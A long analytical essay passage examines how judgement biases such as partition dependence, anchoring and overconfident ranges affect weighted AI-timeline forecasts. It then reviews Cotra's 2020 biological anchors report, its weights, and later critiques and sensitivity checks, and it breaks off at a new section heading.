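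The effect has held up fairly well, though it now looks smaller. *Revisiting Partition Priming in Judgement Under Uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated a set of earlier experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich with 603 Americans recruited online. Ding and Feldman called the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than in the original. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*.

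Partition dependence may also affect how people divide money or choose between products. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How Subjective Grouping of Options Influences Choice and Allocation*, found it in both, but it was weaker among people with more experience distinguishing the options. Three later experiments with 300 participants, in *Partition dependence consumer choice*, closely matched the earlier study's methods but found no reliable effect when people chose sweets from several bowls. Choosing sweets differs greatly from stating a probability, so these null results are stronger evidence against the effect in product choice than in forecasting.

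Weights on models are also similar to the weights people give to their aims in a decision. Someone comparing jobs might score each one on pay, interest and commuting time, and then decide how much each attribute matters. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight attributes in decisions with three objectives, and varied whether they described those objectives with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This *splitting effect* appeared with several ways of eliciting weights, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from people's overall judgements of the options.

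*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* attributes the splitting effect to people dividing the weight equally within each branch of the tree and then adjusting too little, much like Fox and Clemen's explanation of their own effect. A related experiment suggests that people don't think very carefully about what a weight does. If the salaries on offer span a wider range, the weight on salary should go up, because the difference between the best and worst salary matters more. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people changed their weights less than the theory requires. Forecasters could make the same kind of mistake by weighting an anchor according to how important it seems, without checking how far it moves the date.

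Suppose a forecaster gives equal weights to four anchors for AI, one of which is a hypothesis about the compute needed to train a neural network. That hypothesis gets 25%. If the forecaster lists it in three versions, with different assumptions about how long training takes, the list has six entries and the hypothesis gets 50% in total. If the forecaster groups the three versions under one heading and divides the weight equally between headings first, the hypothesis gets 25% again.

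Real forecasters don't weight equally, and the biological anchors report of 2020 certainly did not, so this example shows the direction of the pull and not its size. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model that allows for a partial pull. It treats a stated probability as a combination of the person's support for an event and a prior belief that all the listed events are equally likely. With n events on the list, we can write this as

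p = (1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where s is the probability the person's evidence supports and λ is the strength of the pull. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports 40% for the neural-network hypothesis and λ is 0.25, a value invented for this example. Listed once among four anchors, the hypothesis gets 36%. Split into three of six, it gets about 43% in total. The forecaster's choice of list now moves the weight by 6 percentage points instead of 25. That is still enough to matter if the anchors imply very different dates, but the true value of λ for people weighting AI anchors is unknown.

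### Numbers that people have just seen

The best-known experiment on anchoring bias is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked people whether the percentage of UN members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people given the number 10 and 45% among people given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

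People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little.

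The same habit may explain why people overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which most people preferred a bet with a 48% chance of winning to one with a 50% chance. The bet they preferred was on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, and the other was on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. Their estimates for the seven draws apparently stayed too close to the 90% chance for a single draw. A forecaster could similarly overestimate the chance that all the developments a technology depends on will happen.

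Anchoring is one of the more reliable results in psychology, at least when the anchor could be relevant to the answer. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated four anchoring questions from a 1995 study by Jacowitz and Kahneman, as part of a project with 36 samples and 6,344 participants. Every sample showed a significant effect on every question. People who were told that Mount Everest is more than 2,000 feet high guessed about 11,800 feet on average, while those told that it is less than 45,500 feet high guessed about 34,500. Its actual height is about 29,000 feet. Both statements were true, so participants could reasonably have taken them as hints.

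Klein and colleagues found that the groups differed by roughly 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original study. But the original figure was an average over fifteen questions from a different design, and the gaps between the groups' actual estimates were smaller in the replication, so the larger differences don't mean that the numbers had more influence the second time.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results from across the literature and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after correction for publication bias. The evidence was weaker for random numbers like those from the wheel, and sometimes showed no effect. It also suggested that effects were smaller when people had incentives to be accurate, which conflicts with Tversky and Kahneman's result on payoffs. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*,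 a preregistered study of 1,968 people, tested these conditions experimentally and found that incentives made little or no difference, which is closer to Tversky and Kahneman's result. Less informative numbers had less effect, and people who thought they knew more about the subject anchored less. For the prices people would pay or accept, the 53 studies reviewed in *Anchoring in economics* show a moderate effect, smaller than early reports suggested.

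These experiments suggest that an earlier report's median of 2050 will influence a forecaster more than a number from a spun wheel, because it is informative. But the forecaster also has a better reason to move toward it, since whoever wrote the report may have known something. It is very hard to tell from the final forecast how much of the movement was learning and how much was bias. The shrinking disagreement in Gordon and Helmer's panels was hard to interpret for the same reason.

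### Ranges that are too narrow

Ranges that people are 90% sure contain the true value typically contain it about half the time. The early studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed mostly used 98% ranges, which should miss the true value on 2% of questions but missed it on about 30%. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this partly to anchoring, because someone who starts with a best guess and moves outward to set the ends of the range will probably stop too soon.

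*Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) asked people for ranges on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Some ranges missed the true answer because people set their widths inconsistently, but the main cause of misses was that the ranges were too narrow for the accuracy of people's information. Sometimes they were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If a forecaster's 80% range for human-level AI ran from 2035 to 2055 and was too narrow by the same factor, it would need to span fifty years instead of twenty.

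In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates: What Does Expertise Buy You?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv found that experts and novices were about equally overconfident when they estimated ranges. They asked students at the University of California, San Diego, and information-technology professionals about both the university and the IT industry, so each group was expert on one subject and not on the other. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth, which should have made the ranges contain the true value more often, but they were also narrower, and the two differences cancelled out.

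How much overconfidence researchers find depends heavily on how they ask. In a study described in an essay Mandelkern co-wrote, people's 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave both ends together. The figure rose to 57% when they gave the ends separately, choosing one value they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high. The two questions mean the same thing, so some of the apparent overconfidence comes from the wording, but 57% is still well short of 80%.

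Tversky and Kahneman found a larger effect of wording with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group gave values that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high or too low, but the values were too high or too low 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's median answers and judged the odds for each. If the two questions had been equivalent, the second group would have answered 9 to 1, but its median was 3 to 1. Its probabilities were slightly too cautious, since events that it gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time. A forecaster who names the year by which a technology has a 10% chance of arriving may therefore draw a different curve from one who gives a probability for a fixed year, and surveys of AI researchers have had a similar problem.

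Agreement between sources can also make people overconfident. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people feel surer predicting the final average of a student who got only Bs in the first year than of one who got a mixture of As and Cs. But inputs agree most often when they are redundant, and redundant inputs, like forecasters who share their errors, add little accuracy. If several AI anchors depend on the same estimate of the brain's computing power, their agreement could lead someone weighting them to choose too narrow a range.

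### Choosing weights after seeing the answer

Forecasters usually look at the combined curve after calculating it, and sometimes go back and change the weights. In the earlier example with forecasters A and B, raising B's weight from 50% to 60% moved the median of the linear pool from 2041 to 2050, and either weight would be easy to defend. A forecaster who had expected 2050 all along could settle on 60% without noticing that the expected date had determined the weight.

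Changing the weights is sometimes justified. Tversky and Kahneman argue that probability judgements should be consistent with each other and with everything else a person believes. If a set of weights implies that a technology would almost certainly have arrived five years ago, and it did not, the weights or the models need to change. But if a forecaster adjusts the weights to fit their original expectation, it is a mistake to present the combined date as support for that expectation, because the adjustment produced the agreement.

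Experiments give this concern only indirect support. Work on motivated reasoning has generally found that people are more critical of evidence when they dislike its conclusion. By analogy, a forecaster might look harder for faults in weights that gave an unwelcome date. But judging someone else's evidence is a different task from choosing weights for several models. The heuristics experiments are also of little help here, because Tversky and Kahneman say that wishful thinking does not explain the biases they describe. A direct test would give all participants the same models, show a random half the combined date while they chose their weights, and compare the two groups' results.

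Anchoring could lead forecasters to stop adjusting their weights once the result is close to the date they already expected, even if they don't want a particular answer. They can at least let readers check for this by writing down the weights before calculating the result, and publishing both sets if they later change them.

### How far the results apply to specialists

Participants in an online study spend a few seconds estimating the height of Everest and have no reason to care about the answer, whereas a specialist who forecasts AI may spend months building a model and then publish it for critics to examine. Knowledge seems to reduce some errors, since people who felt they knew more anchored less, and experienced people showed weaker partition dependence in their choices. But the IT professionals were as overconfident as the students, and Tversky and Kahneman report that experienced researchers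 make the same errors when they judge intuitively. Giving one of a model's anchors a weight of 30% instead of 20% is usually an intuitive judgement, even when the modelling before it was careful.

A specialist who knows a great deal about how neural networks work in 2026 may still know little about what will happen by 2050, and nobody can practise forecasts of that length and learn from the results. The experiments don't show whether specialists would do better or worse than the students under those conditions.

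We also can't correct a particular forecast by applying the average error from an experiment. If people's ranges are typically half as wide as they should be, doubling every forecaster's range would make the ranges too wide for those who had already allowed for this. Cooke's seed questions are one way to identify those forecasters.

### Tests of remedies

Rewarding accuracy has not reliably removed these biases. Tversky and Kahneman found that people still gave ranges that were too narrow when their pay depended on a scoring rule that rewarded calibration. Changing the question has worked better. In Haran's doctoral work, participants saw the whole range of possible values divided into intervals and gave a probability for each one. This reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. Some of the improvement may come from partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly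 across the intervals shown, which widens the forecast when there are many intervals. If so, the width of the forecast will depend on how the analyst divides the range, and anyone using the method to forecast AI would have to choose carefully how many intervals to put after, say, 2060.

Another method asks experts for realistic lower and upper limits and a best guess, without specifying a confidence level, then asks how sure they are that the truth lies within the limits. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a test in which experts' 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, an average overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). The researchers called this a substantial improvement on previous studies. The 68.1% is better than the 39% and 57% found with the other two ways of asking, but the people and questions were different, so the method may not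 explain the whole difference.

*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) reproduces comments by the psychologist Jon Baron, who thought that no mathematical correction would work consistently but that some psychological methods might help a lot. He also said that he did not know the literature well. His view fits these results, and the problem that a standard correction would treat careful and careless forecasters alike.

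To reduce partition dependence, a forecaster can assign weights under several different lists and see whether the totals agree. The formula given earlier suggests a more precise check for dates. Suppose someone's evidence supports a 10% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050, and λ is 0.2. Each question has two possible answers, yes and no, so the pull is toward 50%. The person will say 18% for 2030 and 58% for 2050, which implies a 40% chance of arrival between those dates. If asked directly about that period, the same person will say 50%. The gap of 10 percentage points is half of λ, so an analyst could use it to estimate the pull and correct all three answers. This works only if the pull is equally strong each time. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias* proposes a similar approach for attribute weights, which estimates how far a person's weights still reflect an equal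 starting division and then corrects them.

Tversky and Kahneman point out that people could learn whether they were overconfident by counting how often their 90% predictions came true, but that people don't naturally group their predictions this way. Calibration training makes them do this grouping, using questions whose answers they can check immediately. That should help forecasters understand what 90% confidence means, but, as with Cooke's seed questions, the skill may not carry over to forecasts decades ahead.

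The evidence on anchoring is a good reason to collect estimates from everyone in a group before anyone speaks. Two widely used protocols do this. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts record private judgements, discuss them with a facilitator, and then agree on a distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", also begins with private estimates, but after the discussion each expert revises them privately and the analyst averages the results. Agreeing on a distribution in SHELF lets the group allow for information that its members share, but a persuasive member may have too much influence. IDEA reduces that risk but leaves the choice of pooling rule to the analyst.

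IDEA often uses the questions that produced the 68.1% result, so there is some evidence for that part of the protocol. The result doesn't show how much the private first round adds. Measuring that would require a comparison with groups that began by talking. Neither protocol can do much about errors that the experts already share because they have read the same reports.

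## The biological anchors forecast and its weights

Ajeya Cotra's long draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known forecast built on weighted anchors. Cotra asked when an AI project could afford the computation needed to train a *transformative model*, a single AI model that would bring about transformative AI (TAI) once many copies of it were running. She thought of transformative AI as AI that would raise economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

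Like Moravec, Cotra needed an estimate of the compute required and a trend in the compute available. She could extrapolate prices and spending, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so she couldn't measure how much compute it would take. She used biology to propose six possible requirements, gave each a weight, and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. The result is a linear pool over amounts of compute, which she then converted into dates.

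### The six anchors

Most of the anchors start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra expected 2020 designs to be less efficient than the brain, so she assumed that a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second.

The short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors all assume an ordinary neural network running at that speed. It would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger networks need more data, and the report estimates the total compute as

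training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ,

where F is the compute per subjective second, P is the number of parameters and KPᵅ is the number of data points. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

The remaining term, H, is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how long the model must run, in subjective time, before its trainers can tell how well it did. Feedback comes almost at once for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one learning to run research projects. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She divided this span "somewhat arbitrarily" into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000.

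The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed and a long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The reasoning is that evolution selected among compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might find a similarly compact way to specify a large model.

The lifetime and evolution anchors do not use the formula. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because AI systems learn from far more data than people do, and a later adjustment raised the median to 10²⁸. For evolution, she assumed an average population of 10²¹ ancestors, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a nematode's, at 10⁴ FLOP per second. That comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons.

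| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's brain up to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
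| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | not specified | 10% |

(The report's text puts the lower end of the long range at 8.8 hours, but 1.7 weeks is the value that fits its stated median of one year.)

The anchors' medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and each anchor is a wide distribution. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's computation by an uncertain factor with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail toward higher requirements. She gave the evolution anchor a similar spread, with its tail toward lower requirements. The anchors therefore overlap heavily, and a requirement of 10³³ FLOP would be unsurprising under at least three of them.

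### Reasons for the weights

Cotra began with the highest compute estimate, asking how likely it was that evolution's amount of compute, or less, would be enough. She answered 90%, and could see a case for 75% but not for 50%. Her main evidence was AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train. On her figures, the world's animals perform more than that in one second, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the first animals with neurons.

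She put 80% on the long-horizon anchor's amount of compute, or less, being enough, since its assumptions are fairly standard or slightly cautious. She gave the four anchors that require less compute 65 percentage points between them, which left 15 for the long-horizon anchor. The evolution anchor's 10 points were also the remainder from a broader judgement.

The case for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently AI systems learn. People reach professional level at StarCraft in a few years, whereas AlphaStar trained for 400,000 subjective years. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. That ability evolved through selection among animals over whole generations, so comparing how well two models learn during training might also take months or years of subjective time.

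But trainers may be able to avoid such long waits. They can reward early steps that usually lead to success later, long chains of reasoning can be built from short ones, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty. Cotra found it highly plausible that such methods would shorten the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude, so she gave the medium horizon the largest weight. Several researchers had also told her that predicting what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training, which supported the 20% weight on the short horizon.

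One of her calculations shows how little the evidence constrained this choice. In it, a fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on. Nobody knew the value of q. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, and the required compute differs by a factor of about 150,000 between the two cases.

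To assess the genome anchor, Cotra considered the cost of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. An ordinary neural network would need about $200 million of compute, but only a little over $2 million if the genome anchor were right. She reasoned that someone would probably have trained such a model already at the lower price.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor less weight because of a similar argument about markets. AlphaStar's training cost about $1 million, and many companies could have paid a thousand times as much for a transformative model, but they didn't. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced it between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and she lowered their weights to match. But companies would also have held back if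 their executives had wrongly doubted that larger runs would work.

### From compute to dates

The model compares the requirement with the most compute anyone would buy for one training run. It assumes that in 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest run costs $1 billion, which gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The price of compute halves every two and a half years, and spending doubles every two years until it approaches 1% of the largest economy's output in the early 2040s. Under these assumptions, affordable compute is roughly 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, 2 × 10³² in 2050 and 10³⁶ in 2100.

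In the model, better algorithms halve each compute requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a maximum total reduction that ranges from 100-fold for the lifetime anchor to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor. The median requirement for the medium-horizon anchor eventually falls from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. By 2050, affordable compute has passed that lower figure but is still well short of the long-horizon and evolution requirements.

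If Gᵢ(t) is the share of anchor i's distribution that affordable compute covers in year t, the probability that someone can afford a transformative model by then is

P(t) = Σ wᵢGᵢ(t).

The summed probability can't exceed 90%, because the model assumes that the remaining 10% of the weight will not lead to transformative AI this century. The model gives a probability of about 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. For 2050, summaries give 46% or 47%. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares the report's inputs with those from a forecasting tournament, gives the lower figure.

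The formula also implies that moving δ points of weight from anchor b to anchor a changes the probability by δ(Gₐ − G_b). In a year when affordable compute covers the whole lifetime anchor and none of the evolution anchor, the lifetime anchor contributes its full 5 points and the evolution anchor contributes nothing. Moving evolution's 10 points of weight to the lifetime anchor raises the lifetime contribution to 15, so a forecast of 30% becomes 40%. If compute covers only 60% of the lifetime anchor, the same move adds 6 points, and once compute covers both anchors fully it adds nothing. The weights on the extreme anchors therefore matter most in years when one is affordable and the other is not.

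### From the model to a personal forecast

The model estimates when the compute needed to train transformative AI will become affordable. Transformative AI could arrive later than that if researchers lack suitable data or training environments, or earlier if they find a cheaper way to build it. Cotra thought these possibilities roughly cancelled out and rounded her overall median to 2050. She considered 2040 the most aggressive plausible median and 2080 the most conservative.

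*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records that she moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022. After two years of evidence, her central estimate was at what had been the edge of the plausible range. Because this was an all-things-considered forecast, the ten-year change may not have come from the anchor weights, and readers cannot tell from the new median alone which inputs changed.

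In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky wrote that he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would translate that into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof. He also gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a two-in-three chance by 2100. These figures draw on the model, but another reader who accepted all its inputs could reasonably choose different probabilities.

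Some forecasters have put outside considerations into the weights themselves. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, adjusted his anchor weights to allow for wars, pandemics and unknown problems. He told readers mostly to ignore the weights and look at the final curve, which made 2025–2040 the most likely period. A weight adjusted in this way no longer measures how plausible the anchor is, so Hobbhahn could not use a new result about, say, horizon length to work out how far to move it.

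The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalled changing the inputs in the report's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. When someone asked whether his intuition had come first, he replied that he thought the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and that his own still played a central part. People who choose weights after seeing the answer can't easily tell whether the model influenced their intuitions or the other way round.

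### Trimming the anchors and shifting them

Kokotajlo thought the 2020 forecast's 5% weight on the lifetime anchor was too low. He also objected that the distribution of training requirements largely decides the date. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, seems to contradict the second point. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's estimates.

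A rough reconstruction can test both claims. In it, each anchor has a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, centred on its median requirement, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Growth follows the model's rates and stops abruptly at each limit. This gives probabilities of 10% by 2030, 53% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, with a median of 2048. The original figures were 8%, 46–47%, 78% and 2052, so the reconstruction is close enough for comparing changes but not for precise dating.

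| Change | Probability by 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2048 |
| Drop lifetime and evolution, scale up the other anchors | 8% | 2046 |
| Keep only the medium horizon, at 90% | 4% | 2047 |
| Move 10 points from evolution to lifetime | 16% | 2042 |
| Lower the estimate of the brain's speed tenfold | 19% | 2040 |
| Lower every requirement a hundredfold | 21% | 2039 |

Alexander is right about the median. The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor have 35% of the weight. Those that require more, together with the 10% reserved for none of the anchors applying, also have 35%, so removing both groups leaves the median unchanged. But the probability by 2030 falls by more than half, because most of it came from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, so the outer anchors matter a great deal to a planner worried about early arrival.

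Kokotajlo's claim is about a different kind of change. Trimming both ends has little effect on the median because the two cuts offset each other, but moving weight from one end to the other, or moving all the anchors together, has no such balance. A hundredfold change in the requirements moves the median by nine years, even though the anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude. This is largely because growth in affordable compute slows once spending reaches its limit in the 2040s.

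The estimate of the brain's speed has a similar effect because five of the six anchors depend on it. In the neural-network anchors, a tenfold error in this estimate changes the compute requirement about sixtyfold, because a slower brain implies both less computation per second and a smaller network that needs less data. Careful weighting of the anchors can't correct an error that most of them share. A shift in the forecast as large as Cotra's in 2022 could come from this input alone or from modest changes to several.

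The requirements distribution strongly influences the date but does not fully determine it. Alexander attributes the report's late date mainly to its growth rates, especially the one for algorithms.

Whether 5% was too low for the lifetime anchor is harder to settle. Faster growth in compute brings every anchor forward, so the short timelines that many forecasters now give do not clearly favour Kokotajlo. Faster growth also allows an earlier test of the lifetime anchor. Alexander reports that effective compute has grown more than tenfold a year, starting from about 10²³ FLOP for the leading model of 2020. By 2026, that would be about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, which is past the lifetime anchor's median, but AI has not multiplied economic growth by ten.

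In the reconstruction, updating by Bayes' theorem reduces a weight of 5% on the lifetime anchor to about 2%, and a weight of 25% to about 12%. The update would be weaker if a transformative model took several years to affect the economy. The update still counts somewhat against the lifetime anchor, even though many people now expect an earlier date, as a forecaster who gave that anchor more weight in 2020 would have.

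Alexander also argues that progress has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because the evaluation organisation METR finds that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. He appears to confuse two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of tasks a trained system can complete, whereas H is how long the system must run in training to produce one useful piece of feedback. If a model trained mostly on next-word prediction can complete hour-long tasks, that is evidence that short-horizon training carries over to longer work. The short-horizon anchor would be right if such training produced transformative AI with roughly the predicted amount of compute.

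### Whether to mix the anchors at all

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected to averaging frameworks that contradict one another. He argued that they all measure the same quantity, so a Bayesian should multiply the distributions together and rescale the result, as with several uncertain measurements of one length. He preferred a single framework with two levels of learning. The lower level is the training of one network, which corresponds to an animal's lifetime, and the upper level is the researchers' search for better designs, which corresponds to evolution.

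Multiplying the anchors' distributions gives very different results from averaging them. With the reconstruction's widths, the product of the lifetime and evolution distributions is centred on 10³⁴·⁵ FLOP and is narrower than either. Yet the chance of a requirement that high under the lifetime anchor, or that low under the evolution anchor, is only about 1.5%. Roodman acknowledged that the combined estimate could fall where both anchors assign little probability, and regarded it as the least unlikely value given both measurements.

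The usual reply is that the anchors are rival hypotheses about which route to transformative AI needs the least compute. If short-horizon training works, the long-horizon anchor is wrong about the minimum compute required, and its estimate should not pull the answer upward. The linear pool is the correct way to combine rival hypotheses. Multiplication also assumes that the measurements have independent errors, but their errors are not independent because they share an estimate of the brain's speed.

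But the anchors don't quite meet the conditions for rival hypotheses either. Cotra thought the genome anchor was most plausible as a way to estimate how much of a neural network's training needs a long horizon, which would make it a special case of the neural-network anchors. She also counted an anchor as having "worked out" if the successful run's compute fell squarely within its distribution. Since the distributions overlap, one run could confirm several anchors. The combined curve is still clearly her probability that a given amount of compute is enough, but the individual weights are harder to interpret or score.

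Under Roodman's two-level framework, a forecaster would at least have to explain how learning within a lifetime and search across designs fit together. The forecaster would still have to use judgement to estimate how much search researchers need to do and how efficiently they do it.

### Evolution as an upper limit

The evolution anchor matters to the forecast partly because readers treat it as an upper bound on the compute required. If simulating all of evolution would suffice, transformative AI becomes nearly certain once that much compute is affordable. Nuño Sempere questioned this in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* because the estimate counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but leaves out their environment. Simulating that environment could take far more compute than simulating the nervous systems. The objection applies mainly to evolution, since providing the environment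 for a model trained on text takes little compute.

Cotra made her 90% conditional on having the necessary data and environments, so Sempere's point does not contradict that figure, but it matters to anyone who reads the model's output as the probability that transformative AI arrives. She also gave reasons why evolution's total might be too high, including that population sizes were not set to save computation and that survival is a noisy signal of ability. But she noted that simulating the DNA of very simple animals might take more compute than simulating their few neurons, and she decided not to lower the anchor, partly as a rough allowance for such omissions. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviewed the criticisms and tried an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

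If Sempere's objection persuaded a forecaster to raise the weight on "none of these" from 10% to 25%, a weight Cotra considered defensible, and to shrink the other weights in proportion, the probability would fall from 8% to about 7% by 2030, from 47% to 39% by 2050, and from 78% to 65% by 2100. The objection has little effect on near-term forecasts, but it weakens confident claims about the whole century. Karnofsky, for instance, supported his figure for 2100 partly by saying that people would by then be able to afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. With the model's inputs, raw compute in 2100 is about a hundred thousand times too small, and the assumed improvement in algorithms makes up the difference.

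### Inputs without uncertainty

The model has a wide distribution for required compute but a single path for affordable compute. Hobbhahn argued that this makes it overconfident, because the rates at which prices halve and algorithms improve are also uncertain and may change over time. Alexander agreed, and suggested that a formal sensitivity analysis with distributions for these rates would have shown how much the forecast depended on them.

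Hobbhahn is right in principle, but widening the inputs would have changed the early probabilities only slightly. Suppose the combined effect of prices, spending and algorithms by 2030 has a standard deviation of 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 60 in either direction. The reconstruction already has a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total rises only to 3.5, and the probability by 2030 rises from 10% to about 12%. The requirement was already so uncertain that extra spread around the same central growth rate makes little difference. A sensitivity analysis would have helped by drawing attention to the central value, which Cotra had said she had spent little time researching.

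### Whether the anchors say anything about the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected the approach altogether. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he distrusted the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculations irrelevant. Similarly, an engineer in 1900 could not have predicted the date of the aeroplane by extrapolating the inputs to existing machines. Yudkowsky added that if current methods would succeed only in the 2050s, people would probably find a better one before then, so the forecast date should be earlier than the model's.

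Moravec's forecast shows why one might distrust such figures, since computers passed his estimate of the brain's speed years ago without matching human abilities. The biological anchors method partly answers this objection by including the compute needed for training, but the brain did not develop by the training methods that AI researchers use. The compute needed for training depends on those methods, and brain size is at best a clue to it.

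Karnofsky conceded much of this. He thought transformative AI would almost certainly not come from one enormous run of trial and error, and that compute was probably not the only major obstacle. He valued the model for setting rough bounds. If by 2060 developers could afford the largest runs that anyone had reason to think necessary, and had spent forty years improving their methods, he could not see how to defend a probability below 25% that transformative AI would arrive by then. This is a reasonable use of the upper anchors, but the argument supports a particular median much less.

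Alexander thinks that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared, and that progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute and steadily better algorithms, as the report assumed. He also says Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. Yudkowsky had argued that either current methods would work sooner than the report predicted or a new method would arrive first, and so far events look more like the former.

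Replacing the anchors with a cruder distribution shows how much the biology contributes to the forecast. Suppose a forecaster keeps the 10% assigned to none of the anchors and spreads the other 90% evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10²⁷ FLOP and the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹. With the reconstruction's growth rates and the medium-horizon anchor's rate of algorithmic progress, this gives a 16% probability by 2030 and a median of 2046, compared with 10% and 2048 for the six weighted anchors. If the even spread starts at AlphaStar's 10²³ instead, the figures become 32% and 2038.

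The anchors between the two ends therefore move the median very little and mainly reduce the probability of early arrival. The choice of lower limit matters more. The limit of 10²⁷ comes from the argument that companies would already have trained a transformative model if it were that cheap. Yudkowsky's criticism is partly right, because the date depends heavily on a judgement about what companies in 2020 knew and were willing to pay for.

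## Other AI forecasts built from weighted models

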